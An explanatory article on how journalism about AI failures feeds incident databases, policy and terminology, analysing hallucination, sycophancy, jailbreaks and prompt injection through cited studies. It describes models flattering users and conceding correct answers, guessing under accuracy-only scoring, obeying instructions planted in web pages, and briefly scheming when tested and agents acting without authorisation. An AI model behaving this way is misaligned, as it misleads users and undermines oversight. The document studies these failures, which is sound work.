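# How news coverage of AI failures shapes safety priorities, laws and lawsuits

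## Three kinds of AI failure, and how to tell whether coverage changed anything

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. Since 2023 journalists have described many of these models' recurring failures with a few terms that researchers used first, chiefly "hallucination", "sycophancy" and "jailbreak". The same terms now appear in company announcements, state laws and lawsuits, but that doesn't prove that news coverage made companies, legislators and courts act. They may have acted on what users, researchers or bereaved families told them, and might have done so without any news coverage.

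Engineers call a recurring way a system goes wrong a "failure mode", and they identify it by its cause or the system's behaviour rather than by the resulting harm. Someone who takes a wrong dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice suffers the same harm whether the chatbot invented the dose, agreed with a dose the person had suggested, or gave a figure its developer had trained it to withhold. Preventing the next case requires knowing which of these happened.

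### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage leads to errors even if the training text contains no false statements. Their proof compares writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that writes can also be used to sort, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. Leaving aside small correction terms, the share of false statements a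 model writes is at least twice the share it would sort wrongly. Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

This does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could also use post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model's behaviour, to teach it to abstain. The researchers argue that this has only partly worked because the field grades models like students in an exam.

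Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of guessing right earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even for a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

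OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

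The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 25% chance of being right now scores an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 points.

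*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 *Nature* paper that develops the same argument, tests whether the scoring rule affects which fixes look worth adopting. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who judged fixes by accuracy would reject it. When the question included a rule equivalent to losing a point for each error, the same procedure raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

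The arithmetic is sound. It is harder to say how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards, because the experiment changed the models' instructions and not their training. Kalai and two of his three co-authors also worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for the company to attribute its product's hallucinations to tests used across the industry.

Even the word "hallucination" covers errors with several causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the correct answer is 1. Counting letters is awkward for language models because they process text in chunks that usually hold several letters, not because they lack some obscure fact. DeepSeek-R1, which first works through the word letter by letter, reliably gets it right. Rewarding models for declining to answer would only hide this error, which better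 reasoning fixes.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Researchers have long suspected that it is caused by human-feedback training, in which people's ratings of answers determine which answers a model learns to give. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters even slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference too, and training can amplify it without anyone asking for flattery.

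Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found such a lean in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave way to users. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers then labelled 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared, using 23 features such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that they would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

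How a small lean becomes a visible habit is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for the training just described). Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that agree with the user before this training, and let Δ be the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for correcting ones. If the training pushes gently, with strength β, the share of agreeing answers changes by roughly

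β × *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ.

The sign of Δ determines the direction of the change. The model becomes more sycophantic on that prompt if agreement gets a higher reward on average, and less sycophantic if correction does. When the model already corrects the user almost every time, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so its behavior barely changes.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often Δ is positive. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they then selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. So human feedback can encourage either agreement or correction, and on most of these prompts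 it favoured correction.

A Meta study from October 2026 further weakens the simple story. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a failure, and they took this into account when they assessed the ratings in three public datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The preference also depended on who did the rating. When a user made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset covering five countries, favoured the less validating answer by 2.3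 points.

The Meta researchers found another source of sycophancy, unrelated to raters. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot can therefore become more sycophantic after training because a company adds a feature that stores facts about users.

Popular accounts tend to omit these qualifications. Stack Overflow's *What can 500 years of journalism teach developers about AI trustworthiness?*, an article for programmers, says that human evaluators "consistently" rate agreeable answers above corrective ones, but the figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not support the claim of consistency.

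### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers mostly train a model to refuse through examples, rather than by writing rules into it. They show it requests it should decline, reward it for declining them, and rely on it to generalise to new requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is strong for requests that resemble the examples but can be weak for others, and it competes with the model's training to follow instructions and be useful. Companies often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, but these miss cases too.

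For this reason, developers measure refusals as rates. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports how often the model's answers stayed within company policy on prompts built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A news story that quotes such a rate without the warning makes the model seem far more likely to break policy than it is for ordinary users.

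In a prompt injection, a third party writes text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. This is often mistaken for a kind of jailbreak, but the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page where someone has planted a sentence addressed to AI systems, and the assistant acts on that sentence. The user has done nothing wrong and may never notice. The attack can work because the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page all reach the model as text, and the model relies only on learned cues to distinguish what it should obey from what it should only read.

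Because the causes differ, a remedy for one failure usually does little for the others.

| Failure | Cause | Remedies | What the remedies leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Facts without a pattern; scoring that rewards guessing | Credit for "I don't know"; checks against sources | A model that gives way when the user insists |
| Sycophancy | Rewards that favour agreement; personal details in the conversation | Rebalanced ratings; a penalty for agreeing with false claims | Invented facts on questions where the user has no opinion |
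| Jailbreak | Refusals that generalise imperfectly | Training on more varied requests; separate filters | False answers to permitted questions |
| Prompt injection | No firm boundary between instructions and other text | Limits on what an assistant may do without the user's approval | Users who are themselves the attackers |

Fixing one kind of failure can also make another worse. A model trained not to give in when users disagree may also keep defending a fact it has invented. A single conversation can contain more than one kind of failure, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken legal theory and then makes up a court case to support it.

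Stack Overflow also lists three problems that people lump together as "hallucination", but it includes scheming, in which a model behaves differently when it detects a test, instead of jailbreaks. Different categories are useful for fixing different problems. News stories create many merged categories, which are labels that cover several failure modes with different causes and remedies.

### What a headline does

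Communication researchers have a vocabulary for the effects of such labels. To frame an event, in the definition by the political communication scholar Robert Entman that *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes, is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient. Entman listed four things that frames do: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. All four fit into two lines, as in this invented headline:

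> Chatbot hallucinates drug dose, leaving pensioner in hospital
> Doctors call for ban on AI medical advice

The problem is a patient with a wrong dose. The verb places the cause inside the chatbot, as a sort of mental lapse, and leaves out both the company that built the product and the tests that rewarded guessing. Pairing a vulnerable person with a defective machine implies the judgement. The second line gives the remedy and presents it as having doctors' authority.

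If the verb were "approves" instead of "hallucinates", the story would imply that the pensioner had a dose in mind and the chatbot went along with it, which looks like sycophancy. With "tricked into giving", the story would be about a jailbreak, and much of the blame would move to the pensioner. A reporter who has not seen the conversation cannot know which verb is right, but has to choose one. Researchers also frame failures. Kalai and colleagues describe the problem as guessing, attribute it to how tests are scored, and propose scoring them differently.

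Framing is how a story presents an event, while agenda setting is the effect that the amount of coverage has on which issues people and officials think important. The idea of agenda setting goes back to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who in 1972 published a study of the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important with the issues that filled the news, and the two rankings were almost the same. This match alone can't show whether the news influenced voters or voters influenced the news, since editors also try to print what concerns their readers.

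The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied a faster way for problems to get official attention, the focusing event, which is sudden, harmful and widely reported. Officials and the public learn of it at nearly the same time, so officials can't easily deal with it quietly. A death that follows months of conversation with a chatbot can become a focusing event, but a 26% error rate on factual questions almost certainly can't, because it has no date or identifiable victim, however much damage the errors do in total. The press's influence is hard to measure in these cases because the event and the reports of it come at nearly the same time.

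### Four tests of influence

Suppose that three weeks after the invented headline, a state senator introduces a bill to stop chatbots from recommending doses. Four kinds of evidence are relevant to whether the coverage caused the bill, and they differ in what they can establish.

The simplest check is timing. If the senator's office had circulated a draft a month before the headline, the headline did not cause the draft, although it may have helped the bill to pass. Timing can rule out influence but is weak evidence for it, because every law comes after many news stories. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published their work on sycophancy in October 2023, so no later article could have first alerted the company to the problem, though one could have made it a higher priority. The dates also have to come from outside the press. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) note in *Informing AI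 Risk Assessment with News Media* that many sources in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, are newspaper articles. An entry there may record when a newspaper noticed a problem, which can be long after the problem began.

A textual trace is wording or a citation in an official or company document that a reader can follow back to a news report, a research paper or a company statement. If the bill's preamble describes the pensioner's case and cites the article, someone in the senator's office had read it. Research papers contain such traces too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an early mathematical treatment of the problem, cites press coverage of hallucinations in its introduction, along with a presidential executive order that called for safeguards against misleading output. These citations are firm evidence that the researchers knew of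 the coverage, but weak evidence that it prompted their work, since researchers routinely open a paper by showing that other people care about the subject, often after they have done the work. Shared vocabulary is even weaker evidence, because a senator who writes "sycophancy" may have taken the word from a newspaper, from a company's blog or from the research that both drew on. An unusual phrase or a particular anecdote is a better trace, and a mistake that only one article made is the best. A missing trace proves little, because legislators seldom cite the news they read.

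Testimony is what decision-makers say about why they acted. A senator may tell a hearing that an article prompted a bill, or an engineer may recall that a week of bad press moved a project forward. Testimony is the only evidence of a motive that nobody wrote down, but speakers choose the account that suits them. A politician gains from a vivid story that voters already know, and a company would usually rather credit its own research than admit that news coverage forced it to act. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, as do messages written at the time and later disclosed in a lawsuit.

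The last test, weighing rival explanations, takes the most work. The senator may have acted because constituents complained, the pensioner's family asked for a meeting, an advocacy group supplied a draft, or a company lobbied for a mild bill to head off a strict one. Inside an AI company, the usual rival explanations are user complaints and internal research. Weighing them means asking what would have happened without the coverage if each explanation were true, and looking for comparable cases, such as a similar failure that got little press or a neighbouring state that had the same headlines and passed nothing. These comparisons can make a claim of influence much more or much less believable, but they cannot settle it, because no two cases match exactly and nobody can list every rival explanation.

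News coverage and other possible causes of a change sometimes depend on each other. A grieving family may need a newspaper to reach a senator, and the newspaper has no story without the family. It is then more useful to ask only whether the family would have got its meeting without the article.

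## Which AI failures get reported, and how reports become official data

Journalists report only a small, non-random share of the cases in which an AI system harms someone. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of AI harm (Booth, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). Governments and researchers have few other public records of AI failures, so they count news stories, and their statistics omit the failures that reporters miss.

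### What makes a failure newsworthy

In 1965 the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news if it is unexpected, negative, easy to interpret and about particular people. A chatbot failure fits that description best when it involves an identifiable victim, a chat log, a famous company and a court filing. The victim gives readers someone to care about and often gives the reporter a family to interview. The log lets the reporter quote the product's exact words. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that in many of the suicides that made headlines between 2024 and 2026, people had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. If the product is famous, the reporter doesn't have to explain what it is. A lawsuit supplies a date, a named opponent and often the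 worst passages of the chat, and American law generally protects reporters from libel claims if they summarise a court filing fairly.

Some failure modes have these features more often than others. A reporter can jailbreak a chatbot herself and publish the result without finding a victim. Sycophancy is hard to notice in a single reply and tends to become news only after a long conversation has ended badly. Hallucinations usually mislead one person about something small, but they reach the news when someone signs and submits the invented text, as lawyers have done. Prompt injections can go unreported because the victims never notice them.

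Researchers who work with incident databases describe the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour "acute, legally visible, and socially alarming events". A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account, because each reached the databases through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. Database definitions add to the bias, since both collections used in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be "sudden". People also have reason to hide some uses of AI, such as unauthorised use at work, so these seldom appear in the databases even if they are common.

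The bias towards famous companies is harder to measure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, cautions that databases built on news overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI, which the study leaves out because it does not file with the regulator, is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet. But OpenAI runs the most widely used chatbot, so it would rank high even if journalists reported every failure. Incidents with an unknown AI developer are stronger evidence of the bias, and Booth reports that they make up more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton attributes this to news coverage that, when a scam circulates on Facebook, names the site's owner, Meta, but not the tool the scammer used.

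### What AI news emphasises

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news of AI incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rose over time, some fell and others rose only intermittently. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. For example, if a theme grows from 200 of 1,000 reports to 300 of 2,000, its share drops from 20% to 15%.

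Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, and his colleagues used a language model to sort entries in the AI Incident Database by type of harm, though they have not yet fully validated the tool. According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interaction with AI, including "ChatGPT psychosis", rose. Reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

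Two studies from 2025 looked at AI risks in the news more broadly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham and colleagues, covers 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use featured most in Australia (38.6%) and least in the US (31.1%). The least covered category overall, at 9.3%, was human-computer interaction, which includes over-reliance and unsafe use and would include much of the harm from sycophancy. The sample ends before 2025, so this does not contradict the rise that Booth describes.

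The researchers compared American outlets using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The outlets furthest to the left and right differed as follows.

| Risk category | Share of articles, left | Share of articles, right |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

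The second row is misleading without examples. Right-leaning outlets wrote about a Google model that depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Coverage of AI safety failures also differed, as left-leaning outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break and right-leaning outlets wrote about human extinction. Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or about 460, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the difference in subject.

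The other study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers the same period but spans 27 countries, with 16,312 articles that describe harm. Societal risks, mainly job losses, other economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. Societal risks were the most common in every region, ranging from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

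GPT-4o did much worse at this sorting task, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human coders, compared with 0.90 in the six-country study. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six of 12 categories in which the model found at least 70% of the examples human coders had found. Those six exclude "system and operational risks", the category they had suggested for performance and safety failures. Both studies classify news mainly by the kind of harm, so neither can show how much coverage went to hallucination, sycophancy or jailbreaks.

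### Is the coverage too kind to the industry?

Both of those studies analyse only articles that describe harm, so they are weak evidence about the tone of AI news as a whole. Findings on tone seem to conflict. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, argues that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Nielsen cites the institute's 2018 study of British media, in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Canadian researchers found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations" of AI.

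More recent publications describe coverage that is less flattering to AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and costs 37%, but 53% mentioned AI's shortcomings. Articles more often said that AI had fallen short of its promises than that it would transform the world. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found that journalists treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as uncertain. João Magalhães, who co-wrote the study, argues that this still serves large technology companies because it leaves little room for people who want to resist the technology.

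*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles about AI were much more likely to be negative, with a predicted probability of 33.1% against 12.8–14.7% in the other regions. But North American articles from the same search that were not mainly about AI were even more likely to be negative, at 40.8%. North American outlets were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson from an AI story, but this gap shrank to 5.0 points once the researchers accounted for the general negativity. North American reporters seem to cover most subjects harshly rather than singling out AI.

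Timing explains some of the conflict, since most of the research that Nielsen cites predates the boom in generative AI. It can't explain all of it, because the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied for their 2026 paper were published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The choice of newspapers also matters. Benefits dominated 58% of the *Wall Street Journal*'s articles but only 29% of the *Washington Post*'s, so a sample with more articles from either paper would have had a different average.

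The choice of sources matters even more. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Even in the first group, 21% of articles gave more weight to the drawbacks, because the journalists added their own criticism. Companies can therefore influence which topics the press covers without controlling how it judges them, so the same coverage can be both industry-led and critical.

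The more serious problem for the reporting of failures may come after a product is announced. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, that coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it and what it cost them. By the time anyone can answer, she said, reporters have often moved on to the next product. A failure that takes a year to show up has little chance of coverage unless a lawsuit puts the product back in the news. None of the content analyses above includes articles from after October 2024, so they can't show whether the later wave of stories about chatbots and mental health changed this.

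### From news story to statistic

A news story can enter the AI Incident Database when someone submits it. Editors combine reports of the same event into one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the number of reports per incident doesn't measure media attention, because a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. People submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover, and almost all of the reports are in English.

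The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, hazards, in which it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
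3. The models repeat the exercise for each article, and if the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common classification wins.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The same model compares the event with similar entries and either merges it with one of them or creates a new one.

The software behind the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds articles to an entry for only four days. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit that stays in the news for a year can produce several. Even within two days, on 26 and 27 September 2026, the monitor listed five entries about unauthorised activity by OpenAI's AI agents, and three of those entries mentioned the same pause in training. The hazard category also includes events in which no AI system did anything.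 On 27 September, these included an economist's warning that AI assistants could speed up bank runs and a congressman's call for a treaty with China on self-improving AI. By then, the monitor held about 17,930 incidents and hazards. The OECD does not independently verify the articles they are based on.

Other organisations then cite the AI Incident Database's totals. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, in the first highlight of a chapter of its yearly AI Index. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article for security professionals, repeats both figures and describes the rise as "reflecting a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings". That is a reasonable guess, but the count alone cannot confirm it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of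 reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) presents an earlier version of the series to general readers and warns that the totals for past years keep changing.

Journalists sometimes draw on databases that are themselves compiled from news reports. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that a *Guardian* article on industrialised deepfake fraud used the database's earlier analysis of news reports. A volunteer could then submit that article to the database.

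Policymakers are an intended audience for these databases. The OECD introduces its monitor by saying that AI legislation is gaining traction and that "effective policymaking needs evidence", although it adds that the contents do not represent its official views. Officials can also cite articles directly, as US state attorneys general did when they wrote to AI companies about "delusional" chatbots. These examples do not prove that an incident count has changed a law, but a lawmaker who checks a newspaper's claim against a database may be comparing it with other news reports.

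### What a rising count can mean

The number of entries in a database depends on how many people use AI, how often each use causes harm, what share of the harm journalists report, and what share of those reports someone submits. Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in one year, journalists report 5% of the cases, and volunteers submit half of the reported cases. The table compares that year with two possible versions of the next year.

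| | Year 1 | Year 2, if only reporting doubles | Year 2, if harm doubles and reporting halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that journalists report | 5% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Cases in the news | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Database entries | 25 | 50 | 25 |

In the middle column, a newspaper could truthfully report that AI incidents had doubled, although nobody was at greater risk. In the last column, the count stays flat while twice as many people are harmed. Both are plausible, because a shocking case can make editors look for similar ones, and familiar failures can stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses the AI Incident Database to build an index for insurers, describes both effects and suggests that growing underreporting "heavily dominates". If so, the rising totals understate the growth in harm.

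The release of ChatGPT shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analyses 3,494 records from the OECD's monitor and finds an average of 12.0 a month before the release and 95.9 after it. The paper calls this a 4.6-fold increase, but its own figures give an eightfold one. Over the same period, many people began using chatbots and newspapers greatly expanded their coverage of AI, so the records cannot show how much of the increase was additional harm.

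Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. The number of matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles that summarised a general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matches rose from 2 to 12, but three of the 12 were reports of safety tests and another three were general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

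Mengesha and colleagues then made an estimate that did not rely on news. They combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's figures on how often different models responded badly and its disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations with bad responses therefore grew by about two-thirds, far less than the nearly tenfold increase a lawmaker would have seen in the OECD's entries alone. Their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

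These estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The absolute numbers are also probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their simulations gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. In most of the remaining simulations, the trend was too weak to classify.

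A simpler correction is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of news about AI. OECD staff reported at a 2026 conference that this ratio was stable even though the number of incidents was rising. By September 2026, the OECD was reporting on its monitor that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. The ratio addresses the concern that incidents are rising only because newspapers write more about AI, but it does not measure safety, because a month full of product launches lowers it even if just as many people are harmed.

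### The case for counting news anyway

The best argument for these databases is that the alternatives are worse or don't exist. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, but he maintains that news is still one of the best public sources on AI harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents* likewise calls media reports a starting point, because many other incidents never become public. Journalists can also uncover failures that a company would prefer to keep quiet, as they have with welfare and criminal justice algorithms.

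Mandatory reporting does not yet fill the gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies responsible for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", but does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports. If a chatbot flattered a user into a ruinous decision, these rules probably wouldn't require anyone to report it, but a newspaper still could.

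A database entry about a real case shows that a failure can happen and often describes how, which is enough to justify investigating it. Verified cases, excluding duplicates and mere warnings, give a minimum for the amount of harm. News data are less reliable for trends, because attention to AI has changed since 2022 and the share of cases reported may have changed with it. If that share were constant, even a database that missed 95% of cases could still show whether harm was growing. Researchers are therefore trying to model the changes in attention. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses methods from disease surveillance, detecting surges of public interest through Google searches, correcting for late reports, and dividing self-driving car incidents by the miles driven.

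No such correction can account for harm that reporters never hear about. For private problems such as conversations about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the chatbots. But company data are also biased. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies that invest more in detecting violations find more of them, so the most careful company can have the worst figures.

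## How "hallucination", "sycophancy" and "jailbreak" changed meaning in the news

Since 2023, reporters have often described AI failures as "hallucination", "sycophancy" or "jailbreak". All three words had narrower meanings before they reached the news. Journalists, companies, dictionaries, chatbot users and researchers all widened those meanings, and journalists were not always first.

### Hallucination

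In computer vision, hallucination was desirable. A face hallucination program sharpens a small, blurred picture of a face by adding plausible detail that isn't in the original. Eric Mjolsness used the term in his 1986 doctoral thesis, and Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a well-known algorithm for the task in 1999.

Researchers in machine translation treated the same kind of invention as a fault. In 2017, Google researchers used "hallucination" for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues, also at Google, applied the word to anything in an automatic summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. If an article mentions "the mayor of London" and the summary adds the mayor's correct name, that name is a hallucination by this definition.

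People usually don't give a chatbot a document when they ask it a question, so they can only check its answer against facts about the world. "Hallucination" therefore came to mean a false statement instead of one unsupported by a source document. Companies were already using the word this way before ChatGPT existed. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true".

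On 29 March 2023, the New York Times' *What Makes A.I. Chatbots Go Wrong?* explained "hallucination" to a general audience and widened its meaning again. Its glossary defines a hallucination as an answer that is "factually incorrect, irrelevant or nonsensical". This covers irrelevant answers, which can be true, and nonsensical ones, which are unlikely to fool anybody. The definition leaves out plausibility, which makes invented answers dangerous. The glossary also attributes hallucinations to limits in the model's training data and architecture, and doesn't mention anything a company might have done differently.

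Five weeks later, the newspaper had trouble applying the new sense. The original version of the New York Times' *When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate* (2023) cited ChatGPT's account of how James Joyce met Lenin as a fabrication and said there was no evidence that the two ever met. Editors later changed this to an encounter "that has never been confirmed", and added "definitive statements on uncertain history" to the errors the example illustrated. The newer sense requires a reporter to know what is true, whereas the older one only requires checking a summary against its source document.

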